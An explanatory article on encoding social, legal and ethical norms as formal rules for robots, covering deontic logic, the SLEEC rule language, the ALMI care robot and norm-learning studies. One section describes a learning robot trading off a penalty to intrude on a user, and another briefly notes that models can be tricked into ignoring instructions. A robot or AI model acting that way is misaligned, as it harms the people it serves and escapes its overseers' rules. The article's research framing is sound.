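# Making robots follow social and legal norms through written rules

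## Norms, directives and robots

People expect robots that share their homes, streets and hospitals to do their jobs without hitting anyone. They also expect them to keep out of private rooms, ask before calling in an outsider, wait their turn and, on the road, obey traffic law. These expectations are norms, which are standards of a group or a legal system for what people ought to do, must not do or may do. Researchers in robotics, logic and law try to write norms in a form that a robot's software can apply, and to build robots that follow them. These robots are embodied agents, which are systems that sense the physical world, choose actions and carry them out with a body, such as a wheeled robot, a car, a drone or a ship.

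### What makes something a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody insists that others do it. Values such as fairness or dignity bear on many actions in many settings, while norms are more local. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene.

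This definition fits manners better than law. A speed limit that most drivers ignore fails the first condition, but it is still law and police can ticket drivers for breaking it. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, in a survey in Villata's collection *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), sort norms by who issues and enforces them. A legal norm needs one body to issue it and another to enforce it. A social norm often develops among people who then enforce it themselves, as when workers shun a colleague who works too hard or too little. A moral norm needs no outside authority. A robot in someone's home may have to take all three kinds into account at once.

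Norms also differ in what they ask for. An obligation requires something, a prohibition rules it out and a permission allows it. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies these notions, usually takes obligation as basic and defines the other two from it. Write O*p* for "it is obligatory that *p*" and ¬ for "not". Then:

- F*p* (*p* is forbidden) means O¬*p*: its absence is obligatory.
- P*p* (*p* is permitted) means ¬O¬*p*: its absence is not obligatory.

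Anything that is neither obligatory nor forbidden is optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) points out that this division holds only if *p* and ¬*p* are never both obligatory. Rules for robots can break that assumption. The encyclopedia also notes that whatever is necessary is true, but what is obligatory may never happen, because people (and robots) violate obligations.

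A permission can conflict with a prohibition. For example, a household might forbid its robot to enter the bedroom but permit it to enter when someone inside calls for help. Under the definitions above, the two rules contradict each other as soon as someone calls. Alechina and colleagues describe a more useful reading, in which an explicit permission is an exception to a general prohibition.

People also grade norms by strength. In English, for example, "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". Malle and colleagues propose that a robot store this strength as a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed).

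### Rules about what counts as what

The norms described so far are regulative, meaning they govern behaviour that would exist without them. For example, people entered bedrooms before there was a rule about knocking. Constitutive norms determine what an act or a thing counts as. The philosopher John Searle gave each kind a typical form in 1969, which Placani presents as "If C do X" for regulative norms and "X counts as Y in context C" for constitutive norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the example of taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying, which counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager.

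Robots need explicit constitutive norms more than people do, because people supply most of them without noticing. For example, a care robot might be required to get the user's assent before it calls for outside help. Its microphones and cameras provide only sound and pixels, so somebody has to decide whether a nod, a mumbled "fine" or ten seconds without an objection counts as assent. Until they do, the robot cannot apply the regulative rule.

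"Counts as" rules can also mark violations. In the approach that Alechina and colleagues trace to the logicians Anderson and Kanger, "*p* is obligatory" becomes "¬*p* counts as a violation". In their library example, keeping a book past its due date counts as a violation, and another rule attaches a fine to it. Software can then look for the violation mark without reasoning about duty itself.

### A directive and four things that resemble it

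A directive is a norm written as a formal rule or plain-language instruction that a robot's software can apply. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes ALMI, a prototype care robot with wheels and an arm. ALMI helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a simple pasta dish, and calls emergency support if it finds the person on the floor. One of its directives, in ordinary words, is to tell the user within ten minutes that it is meal time, unless the user is busy with something personal, in which case the robot reminds them later.

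The robot's goal is to make a plate of pasta. That goal ends when the pasta is ready, whereas the directive about interruptions applies every day, whatever the robot is cooking. A robot can also break a norm while reaching its goal. *NormAct* (2026), a test of embodied agents on tasks such as turning off taps and keeping out of private rooms, therefore scores the stated goal and the unstated norm separately. In the hardest condition, the agent receives the goal and no hint of the norm. In the easiest, it receives the applicable rule in words, which amounts to a directive.

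A user's command, like "Bring me the colander", comes from one person at one moment and carries that person's authority. A directive applies no matter who is speaking, and it may forbid the robot from obeying a command, such as an order to film a guest in the bathroom.

A reward signal is a number that a learning robot receives after an action and tries to maximize over time. Suppose that during training the robot earns 10 points for serving a meal and loses 3 for walking in on the user in the bathroom. If it can serve on time only by walking in, it nets 7 points by doing so and 0 by waiting, so it learns to walk in. A 12-point penalty would keep it out, but not if another task were worth 20 points. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a 12-point penalty that arrives twenty steps after the intrusion counts for only about 1.5 points.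 Alcaraz helped to design a training framework that scored moral conduct in this way, and now considers it acceptable for ethics, where compromise is normal, but wrong for norms, where compliance is an obligation rather than a preference. Malle and colleagues want robots to add up the penalties for violations in cases where every available action breaks some norm, which means weighing norms against each other rather than against the reward for a task.

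The fifth item is an engineering safety limit, such as a cap on the speed of the arm. The cap is the same whether the arm is passing the salt or opening a visitor's handbag, so a robot could search the handbag without exceeding any such limit. Some hazards, however, depend on the meaning of a scene. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove or peanuts away from a person with a nut allergy. A speed cap cannot enforce these constraints, so developers have to express them in some other way, and the result often looks much like a directive.

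### Where a norm can enter the machine

A robot runs a loop. Its sensors produce readings, which perception software turns into facts, such as "a person is lying on the floor". A planner picks actions based on those facts and the current goal. Controllers then move the wheels and the arm, the sensors register the result, and the loop repeats, often within a fraction of a second.

Some norms take effect before the loop runs. Calinescu and colleagues begin with the robot's equipment. A camera raises privacy questions for the user and bystanders, and a robot that can tell when a patient is unwell needs a way to call for help, because that ability brings a duty of care. During training, developers can label example situations, such as falls with and without the user's assent, as compliant or not. They can also check a model of the design against the rules before switching the robot on.

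Inside the loop, perception has to supply the facts a directive depends on, such as whether the user is busy. The planner then treats each type of norm differently. In the scheme of Malle and colleagues, a prescription (their word for an obligation) creates a goal, with a priority that matches the strength of the demand. A permission confirms a goal the robot already has. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal when a step or consequence of doing so is prohibited. Comparing every possible plan with every norm would soon take too much computation, so they suggest that the robot work mainly from a short list of prescriptions for its present setting and ask a person when a goal is not on the list.

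The last place for rules is between the planner and the motors, in a guardrail, a separate program that monitors events and proposed actions. It can block an emergency call or require one. Because the guardrail is separate, developers can change a rule about consent without retraining the whole robot.

### Preventing a violation or answering it

Suppose the household wants the robot to stay out of the bathroom while someone is in there. An engineer can use regimentation, which makes entry impossible, either by having the planner discard every route through that door or by having a guardrail block the command to the wheels. Or the engineer can use enforcement in the narrow sense, which leaves the robot able to enter but has a system detect the entry and respond by making the robot back out and apologise and by sending the care provider a report. Alechina and colleagues discuss this second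 approach as sanctioning, and count regimentation as a form of enforcement too.

Regimentation gives more assurance than enforcement but less flexibility. A robot that is physically unable to enter the bathroom cannot help a user who slips in the shower. Enforcement allows for such exceptions, but it works only where the system can observe violations. Nobody can fine a driver for speeding without measuring the car's speed. Sanctions are also harder to apply to machines. A fine may make a person drive more slowly, but it has no direct effect on a robot. The sanction has to fall on the owner or the manufacturer, or be applied to the robot as a penalty in training, which the robot may learn to trade off against other rewards.

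An enforcing system can also let the action happen and then undo its effects. Alechina and colleagues treat this as a kind of regimentation. It can be easy among software agents, but it requires the enforcing system to control the effects of the agents' actions.

### What a body adds

A household robot seldom offers that control. No program can return spilled boiling water to the pot or make a stranger forget a photograph they have seen. For acts like these, responding afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention.

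Deadlines are also harder to keep. An obligation with a deadline comes into force when its condition occurs, and the agent violates it if the deadline arrives before the required result. ALMI has four minutes to call for help after a fall. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design that would miss this limit because the robot was slow to stop fetching ingredients. A user's consent may hold for days or weeks, while the sensors refresh many times a second, so engineers have to decide how often the robot should check that the user still consents.

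Robots can also fail to sense the facts that a rule depends on. Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, recalls in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the rule against injuring humans because it could avoid people. The robot was avoiding sources of heat, so it would presumably have avoided a radiator too. Even a correct reading can leave the relevant fact unclear. For example, a person on the floor who is silent may be refusing help or may have lost consciousness. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought that artificial agents could not recognise the relations that define a social context, such as who is doing what, in which role and where. Models that process images and language together have since become much better at this, though Sermanet and colleagues warn that they still hallucinate, and that people can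 trick them into ignoring their instructions.

A robot also affects people who never chose to deal with it. The user of a care robot can agree to its camera, but the robot may film a visiting plumber before anyone asks for his consent.

### From Asimov's laws to plain-language rules

The most famous rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942) introduced three laws: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. The laws already conflict in this story. A robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch a vital fuel but senses danger at the source, and it runs in circles because the second law requires it to go on and the third requires it to retreat. It breaks out only when a man walks into the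 same danger and the first law overrides the other two.

Real roboticists had the more basic difficulty of implementing the laws. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, quotes Rodney Brooks of iRobot, who said he could not build the laws into his machines, and Daniel Wilson, who complained that "they are in English. How the heck do you program that?" Singer put more weight on the fact that armies pay for robots in order to harm people. He also recalls an Asimov story in which the robots recognise only one group of people as human and commit genocide while obeying the first law. The regulative rule in that story is intact, but the constitutive rule about who counts as human is faulty.

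Some researchers got around Wilson's complaint by writing norms in formal languages, which have a fixed grammar and fixed meanings, instead of English. Many of these languages are built on temporal logic, which handles statements about what happens next, always, or until something else happens. In 2018, Alechina and colleagues sorted this work by whether a violation appears in a single state (a car parked in a forbidden place), in a single action (more than three schoolchildren entering a shop together), or only over a stretch of behaviour (a duty still not done by its deadline). ALMI's directives belong to this tradition.

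Large language models offer another way to give robots rules. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, repeat the 2009 complaint and reply that developers can now steer a robot with rules in ordinary language, by listing them in the model's prompt as a "constitution". This deals with the programming problem Wilson had in mind, but it does not give the sentences a fixed meaning, which is partly why formal rules remain in use. In 2026 Calinescu and colleagues still write their rules in a fixed grammar, which lets a program search them for conflicts before the robot goes into anyone's home.

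## Turning principles into written rules

A fixed grammar is useful only once someone has decided what the rules should require. Most codes of ethics for AI go no further than principles such as autonomy, privacy and dignity. A robot cannot carry out "respect autonomy" because the phrase does not specify when to act, what to do or how to check for success. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for turning such principles into rules, which it calls SLEEC rules because the norms behind them are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

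### Finding a proxy

Their example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home and monitors the person's wellbeing. It can pick up clothes, recognise speech, talk, work the lights and curtains, and call a support team. The procedure has five stages, which users, carers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and others are supposed to work through together:

1. Choose the principles that matter for this robot in this setting.
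2. Find a proxy for each principle, match it to something the robot can do, and write a simple first rule.
3. Look for ways in which the simple rule threatens other principles.
4. Where principles pull against each other, decide which matters more in this setting and write exceptions accordingly.
5. Label the rule, record its effect on each principle, and take the new version back to stage 3.

Townsend and colleagues begin their list of principles with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (not harming people), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. Like Ross, they do not rank these duties. They add other principles, such as autonomy and privacy, from law, professional codes and guidelines on AI. Some philosophers try to derive the whole list from one principle, as utilitarians do from benevolence. The procedure does not require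 settling that dispute, because someone who thinks a duty is derived can still accept it as a duty.

One principle can lead to many rules. In adult care, respect for dignity might mean using a person's preferred title, keeping their medical details confidential, letting them make their own tea, or helping them put on religious dress. It might also mean leaving doors open so that they can move around easily, though this reduces their privacy.

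A proxy is something concrete that stands in for a principle. Getting the user's assent and following their instructions are both proxies for autonomy, and the robot can do them because it recognises speech. Non-maleficence covers harm to the user's body and state of mind. Privacy covers who can see the user undressed and who can see their data. The curtains protect visual privacy. Calls to the support team protect safety, but a video call could show the user half dressed, so one of the first rules allows video only when a distressed user is fully clothed.

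A rule can only require capabilities the robot has. For example, a robot that cannot read facial expressions cannot follow a rule about worried faces, although engineers may add the capability if such a rule is needed.

A proxy for a principle always leaves something out. For example, someone who says yes because they are tired of being asked has assented without exercising much autonomy. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a set of privacy rules likewise captures only some key features of privacy.

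### Revising a rule

Their rule about curtains shows the stages most clearly. It starts from autonomy, so the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. But this could violate the user's privacy if they are undressed. The writers decide that privacy matters more in that case and add an exception that the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

This exception can itself cause harm, because a user who asks for daylight and is refused may become very upset. So the writers add an exception to the refusal, and the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. They record the effects of each exception as they go. Refusing is good for privacy and for explaining the robot's conduct, but bad for autonomy and psychological health. Opening the curtains for a distressed user reverses most of these effects.

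A carer in the same position would probably fetch a dressing gown. A dressing robot could do this too, but the rule only lets it choose between open and closed curtains. Townsend and colleagues mention another gap themselves, which is that opening the curtains at night with the lights off would expose nobody. Another of their rules has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone unless the home is on the third floor or above, but a new building across the street could let people see in even at that height.

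The paper calls the work a proof of concept and reports no sessions with actual users or carers. Its example shows how a group could keep track of its reasons, but not that a real group would arrive at this rule or agree on any rule.

### The rules of the ALMI robot

Calinescu and colleagues, who include three of the 2022 authors, restated the procedure in 2026 as part of a longer process. They first list the robot's capabilities, then choose principles, find proxies, map the proxies to those capabilities and write the rules. They then check the rules against each other, build the robot and verify its design. They may return to an earlier step if they find a problem at any point.

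The ALMI project chose its robot's two jobs, helping with a meal and calling for help, together with potential users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. The principles came from sources such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the OECD's AI principles and European data protection law. Thinking about norms also changed the list of capabilities. Concern for the user's welfare and autonomy suggested a timer for meals, a way to notify the user, a check on whether the user is busy, and a way to postpone the reminder. For autonomy, the path from principle to rule is:

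- Principle: respect the user's autonomy.
- Proxy: the user's assent to a call for outside help.
- Capability: `humanAssents`, a value the robot can query, which it gets through voice recognition.
- Rule: R3, below.

Names that begin with a capital letter are events, which happen at a moment. Names that begin with a lower-case letter are measures, which the robot looks up when it needs them. R1 covers the meal reminder:

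```
R1  when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
    unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

R2 has no exception, so assent plays no part when there is smoke:

```
R2  when SmokeDetectorAlarm
    then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

R3 starts by requiring a call after a fall:

```
R3  when HumanOnFloor
    then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

Its second half forbids the call if the user does not assent:

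```
    unless (not humanAssents)
    then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

(R2 and R3 can clash if a smoke alarm goes off just after a fall.)

Each of these rules requires less than it seems to. The robot satisfies R1 as soon as it issues `RemindLater`. R1 doesn't ensure that the later reminder arrives, so another part of the software has to. This matters because the user has a cognitive impairment and may well forget the meal.

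R3 has a more dangerous flaw, which comes from its proxy. Its exception applies when the robot has no assent, and an unconscious person cannot give any, so R3 strictly forbids a call for the person who needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues repair it with a new measure, `userResponsive`, so that the ban applies only to someone who is able to answer and does not assent. The robot must then be equipped with a new capability to ask whether the person is okay and recognise whether they respond.

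### The SLEEC language

ALMI's rules are written in a small language, described in full in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design the language. They strongly preferred "when ... unless" to the nested "if-then-else" of ordinary programming because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

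A specification has two blocks, one for definitions and one for rules. The running example is a drone that looks for a fire at a warehouse, reports its position to a human operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. It may film bystanders on the way, and it has a loud alarm that people nearby may not appreciate. Its definitions are:

| Name | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `CameraStart` | event | The operator turns on the camera and starts recording |
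| `BatteryCritical` | event | The battery is very low |
| `SoundAlarm` | event | The drone sounds its alarm |
| `GoHome` | event | The drone flies back to its base |
| `personNearby` | measure, true or false | The drone has detected a person |
| `temperature` | measure, a number | Air temperature |
| `windSpeed` | measure, an ordered scale | Light, moderate or strong |
| `ALARM_DEADLINE` | constant | Time allowed for the alarm, which may be set at deployment |

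An event can come from a person, a component such as the battery sensor, or the drone itself. A measure always has a value available, at least in theory. A constant holds a setting that may differ from one drone or site to another.

The simplest rule joins a trigger to a response. The trigger is one event, and it can carry a condition on measures:

```
Rule1  when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm
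```

Rule1 requires the drone to warn anyone who is near when recording starts. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the rule an exact meaning by translating it into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that react to events. An event called *tock* marks each unit of time that passes. The translated rule is a process that waits for its trigger, monitors the response, and returns to waiting once the response is complete. Rule1 sets no deadline, so any number of tocks may pass before the warning, and a drone that warned the person an hour later would still comply.

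The word `within` adds the deadline:

```
Rule2  when CameraStart and personNearby
       then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
```

This response translates to 2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip). "SoundAlarm → Skip" means that the monitoring ends once the alarm sounds, and "2 ◀" means that the alarm must sound within two time units, here seconds.

The loudspeaker may be broken, or another rule may forbid the alarm because the person is too close. `otherwise` provides a fallback for when the deadline passes:

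```
Rule2_a  when CameraStart and personNearby
         then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
         otherwise GoHome
```

A response can also be a ban, which uses `not`:

```
Rule3  when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

The operators may be at the drone's base, and they do not want it to arrive with its alarm blaring. Here `within` means "for the next five minutes", and the language requires it in every ban. "Sound the alarm" is complete when the alarm sounds, but "do not go home" is never complete, so without a time limit a single alarm would keep the drone away from its base for ever. With the limit, the ban translates to Wait(300), which lets 300 seconds pass and then goes back to waiting for the trigger.

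The time limit has a drawback, as ALMI's R3 shows. If the user refuses help, R3 forbids the call for only four minutes, so a robot that called in the fifth minute, against the user's wishes, would not break the rule.

Finally, `unless` adds an exception, which the literature calls a defeater:

```
Rule4  when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
       unless personNearby then GoHome
       unless temperature > 35
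```

Under Rule4, unlike Rule1, sounding the alarm near people counts as antisocial. The drone sounds it if nobody is near and otherwise flies home. Above 35°C, the rule requires nothing, whether or not someone is near, because Getir Yaman and colleagues take such heat as a sign of fire and think that a fire outweighs a bystander's privacy. The last defeater that holds decides the outcome, although researchers have also read chains of "unless" in other ways. When a rule has several responses, curly brackets show which one a defeater belongs to.

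A heatwave can also push the temperature above 35°C, and then the drone may film bystanders even if there is no fire. In the tock-CSP translation, the drone reads the measures for Rule4 immediately after the camera starts, so a person who walks into view ten seconds later has no effect until the next recording.

The language has no word for permission, so Rule4's last line grants it by lifting a requirement. The language also has no way to mark one rule as stronger than another. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built software that applies such rules while a robot is running. They use a version of the language that adds `SCOPE`, which limits a rule to a setting such as mealtime, and `AFTER`, which delays a response, for example to give a patient a minute's rest between exercises.

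### Learning norms from the people concerned

So far, experts have written the rules before the robot meets the people it will serve. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues at Brown University (2020) argue that designers should instead start by finding out, through experiments, which norms people hold in the places where the robot will work.

In one study, researchers showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Participants had a minute per picture to type norms. One group typed what one is "supposed to do here", and the other typed what one is "not allowed to do here". They produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average. Prescriptions came more easily than prohibitions and were more specific to each scene. Of the ten most common prescriptions for each scene, 87.5% appeared in no other scene's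 top ten, compared with 46% of prohibitions.

A second study gave 100 people a scene and a list of actions, half of which were norms for that scene and half norms for other scenes. More than 90% recognised the scene's own prescriptions, while only about half accepted those from other scenes. The contrast was much weaker for prohibitions. People accepted them in 70% to 82% of answers, whether or not they belonged to the scene, and took longer to decide.

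These results are a problem for any method that relies on asking people for rules, including the York procedure. Prohibitions matter a great deal when a robot moves among vulnerable people, but people list fewer of them and are less sure where they apply. Watching people does not solve the problem either because, as Malle and colleagues point out, observers can rarely tell what a community prohibits when its members obey the prohibitions.

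Their design for a robot stores norms as a grid. Each entry links a context, such as a patient's room, to an action, such as being quiet, with a strength from −1 (prohibited) to +1 (prescribed). The starting entries come from the experiments and from sources such as nursing manuals and interviews. The simulated robot then plays a "norm learning game" with a teacher from the community. The teacher might tell it that it is at the front desk and must take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a plan, and the teacher corrects it. The robot may have mistaken the context, missed a norm (pain medication needs the chief physician's permission) or given a norm the wrong strength, for instance by walking through an open door before announcing itself. Efficiency is also treated as a norm, perhaps with a strength of 0.3, so the robot can weigh speed against politeness on one scale.

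As of 2020 this design had not been fully tested, but later studies have examined parts of it. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, people taught a simulated healthcare robot, and 89.5% of them both told it what to do and judged what it proposed. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, report that people switch between the two methods depending on the robot's recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a simulated robot learned from both kinds of teaching to reach its goal with few violations, but it only had to move around a grid of rooms.

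There is less evidence from physical robots. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) describes a robot that learned, in simulation and in the real world, who owned which objects and what it was allowed to do with them. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper asked in each new place whether certain actions were permitted, and learned the answers without forgetting earlier ones. However, the experimenter gave those answers, based on previous studies, and Pepper visited only two places of each kind.

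Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether language models can work out a norm that nobody states, which the other studies here did not expect of a robot. The model controls a newcomer in a small simulated café, shop or other public place with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as an odd way of queuing. It has 200 steps to infer the rule from how the others behave and from public sanctions, and then has to do its errands in new situations. The strongest model finished the task without a violation in 55.3% of tests. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned but learned little from seeing others sanctioned, so a care robot with the same weakness would have to walk in on somebody before it learned not to.

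Learning norms from people also poses a moral problem. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) presents a system that people can teach in ordinary language, but warns that a robot could pick up racial stereotypes or outdated ideas about gender this way. It concludes that moral norms need some basis beyond what a community believes. A written rule can contain the same prejudices, but a reviewer can find and remove them before the robot acts.

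In practice the two approaches overlap. The Brown robot starts with a list its designers compiled, and Calinescu and colleagues concede that a user's preferences may be unknown until the robot is in the home. The case for writing rules in advance is strong for acts like calling an ambulance or filming a bathroom, where the first mistake may be serious. It makes more sense to let residents teach the robot how loudly to speak in the common room.

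### Whose judgement the rules contain

The York procedure's legitimacy depends on who takes part. De Sanctis and colleagues followed it for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. They drafted the rules themselves and revised them through interviews with four experts, but no patients or nurses. The experts all worked in computer science or related areas and had published on SLEEC rules. They were recruited by convenience sampling, meaning that they were easy to reach.

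The experts improved the rules in several places. If the room is too warm but the patient wants the door closed for privacy, the robot now asks before leaving it open. The experts also helped add a rule for a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising. The robot encourages the patient, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence.

A nurse might have objected to that rule, because tiredness during exercise can be a sign of low blood sugar. The robot receives glucose readings from the patient's watch, but the rule doesn't use them. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software, which may well detect the danger. Still, the rule as written would have the robot encourage a patient to keep exercising when they need to stop and eat.

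The experts disagreed most sharply about a rule on medical data. When a person asks for a patient's data, the robot shares it unless the patient has not consented or the person has no authority to see it. In those cases, the robot refuses and explains why. The authors had linked the refusal to autonomy because it depends on the patient's consent. One expert said that the refusal reflected a legal requirement and did not promote autonomy, while two others thought that it did protect autonomy. The authors agreed with the first expert, and the final version links the refusal to privacy and explanation instead. The remaining expert pointed out that the rule involves both the patient and the person asking, so the authors now record whom each principle serves.

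The robot behaves the same under either label, but the label matters when somebody wants to add an exception. Under the York procedure, a group that sees the consent clause as a matter of autonomy can weigh it against the patient's welfare, as it did with the curtains, while a group that sees it as law has to ask a lawyer which exceptions are allowed. With four experts and a split of two to one, the interviews cannot settle which reading is right. They show that people who know the method well can agree on what a robot should do but disagree about why.

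### Circumstances that no rule covers

A larger group would still miss things. Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances". Both York papers quote this sentence and accept it.

ALMI shows how the problem grows. Under the repaired R3, the robot calls emergency support when someone is on the floor and does not respond. If a plumber is lying under the kitchen sink with earphones in, the robot will ask if he is okay, get no answer and call. An engineer can add an exception for plumbers, but then the robot might not call when the user slips while looking under the sink. The repair is still worth making because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fall, but it replaces one unforeseen case with another.

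Philosophers disagree about whether a rule could be complete even in principle. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge think that a moral principle can refer to all the relevant exceptions at once without listing them. John Horty doubts that anyone could formulate fully qualified rules, let alone learn or reason with them. Richard Holton ends his principles with the clause "That's it!", which means roughly that nothing else relevant is present. People can use such a clause because they are fairly good at noticing when something else matters. ALMI has no measure for whether something else matters, and nobody knows how to build one that works in every kitchen.

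Townsend and colleagues therefore give up on completeness. Writers can always add another "unless" to a rule, so they stop when further work would not increase their confidence in it. This is sensible advice, but it relies on the writers' confidence, and four people with similar training may become confident quite early. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss ethically relevant situations even after the interviews.

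Calinescu and colleagues' stronger reply is that the process can end without a robot being built. The people involved may fail to agree on the rules. A rule may need a capability that is impossible or too expensive to build, such as a reliable test of whether a silent person is conscious. Or the designers may remove so many intrusive capabilities that the robot is no longer useful. In each case, the researchers recommend cancelling the project, which they consider a good outcome because it keeps a robot that would violate norms out of people's homes.

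This answers the objection that the method will produce a rulebook for any machine, even an unsuitable one. But it works only for gaps that somebody notices. A team that never thought of the plumber has no reason to cancel anything. Calinescu and colleagues list open problems, including how to define formal criteria for when a set of rules is good enough.

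## Exceptions and broken duties

Norms have to allow for exceptions and cover what should happen after somebody breaks them, but an ordinary if-then rule does neither. A household robot that must stay out of the bedroom at night should still go in when someone calls for help. If it goes in without such a reason, it should at least let the sleeper know it is there. Exceptions and broken duties are both hard to express in logic, and the groups that write rules for robots handle them differently.

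### Rules that give way

A rule is defeasible if people draw its conclusion by default but withdraw it when they learn of an exception. Classical logic, by contrast, is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the user's request is enough to prove that the robot must open the curtains, it is still enough after the robot learns that the user is undressed.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by removing "unless" before any reasoning starts. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, but this isn't part of the sentence's meaning, because a speaker can add without contradiction that she may join remotely from there. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ (if ψ is false,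 then φ).

This matters for anyone writing rules. "Open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not forbid the robot to open them in front of an undressed user. It only stops requiring the robot to do so. A writer who wants a ban has to state it in a second half. Troquard and colleagues read "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" as (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ). The curtain rule then becomes three plain conditionals, in which "open" stands for a duty to open the curtains:

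- asks ∧ dressed → open
- asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain
- asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

Standard solvers can work out the robot's duties from these formulas and its sensor readings, but this is slow in the worst case. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of such rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, and no known algorithm solves coNP-complete problems in polynomial time. This may not matter much in practice, since Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules rather than hundreds.

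Another problem with the translation is that the robot has to determine whether each exception holds. If a calm user asks it to open the curtains and it can't tell whether the user is dressed, classical logic gives it no duty at all. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in two logic programming languages, where "not dressed" means that the program has no proof that the user is dressed. Without a reading, the robot treats the user as undressed and keeps the curtains closed. If the programmers had named the fact "undressed" instead, the same missing reading would make the robot open them.

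### Two readings of "unless"

A single "unless" is now clear enough, but a chain of them can be grouped in two ways. Take Rule4, which tells the firefighting drone what to do when its camera starts. With brackets, the two readings are:

```
last-match:
  (SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome)
  unless temperature > 35

nested:
  SoundAlarm unless personNearby then
  (GoHome unless temperature > 35)
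```

The York language uses the last-match reading. Its formal translation tests the last exception first and, if it is true, skips everything before it. Otherwise it works back towards the start of the rule.

Troquard and colleagues use the nested reading. For a trigger C₀ with response O₀, and exceptions C₁ and C₂ with responses O₁ and O₂, they define the rule as:

- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
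- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

Here C₂ makes no difference unless C₁ is true. De Sanctis and colleagues built their runtime software, or enforcer, on this definition. They write that the last exception takes priority over the others, which suggests the last-match reading. But their code returns the first response whenever C₁ is false, even if C₂ is true.

Now suppose the camera starts with nobody near and an air temperature of 40°C. Under the last-match reading, the heat exception is true, so the rule requires nothing. Under the nested reading, the first exception is false, so the temperature never comes into it and the drone must sound the alarm. The full table is:

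| Person near? | Above 35°C? | Last-match reading | Nested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound alarm | Sound alarm |
| Yes | No | Fly home | Fly home |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The readings differ in only one row, so a few spot checks could easily miss the difference. They give the same result in every case of the curtain rule, which both groups use as an example, because its last exception leads to the same response as its first line (open the curtains).

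The linguistic argument doesn't settle how a chain of "unless" clauses groups either, because it concerns only a single "unless". Troquard and colleagues mention the other grouping in a footnote and say a similar analysis would work for it. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, also remove "unless" from York rules before analysing them, by splitting each exception into a case where it is false and one where it is true. Their method works with either grouping.

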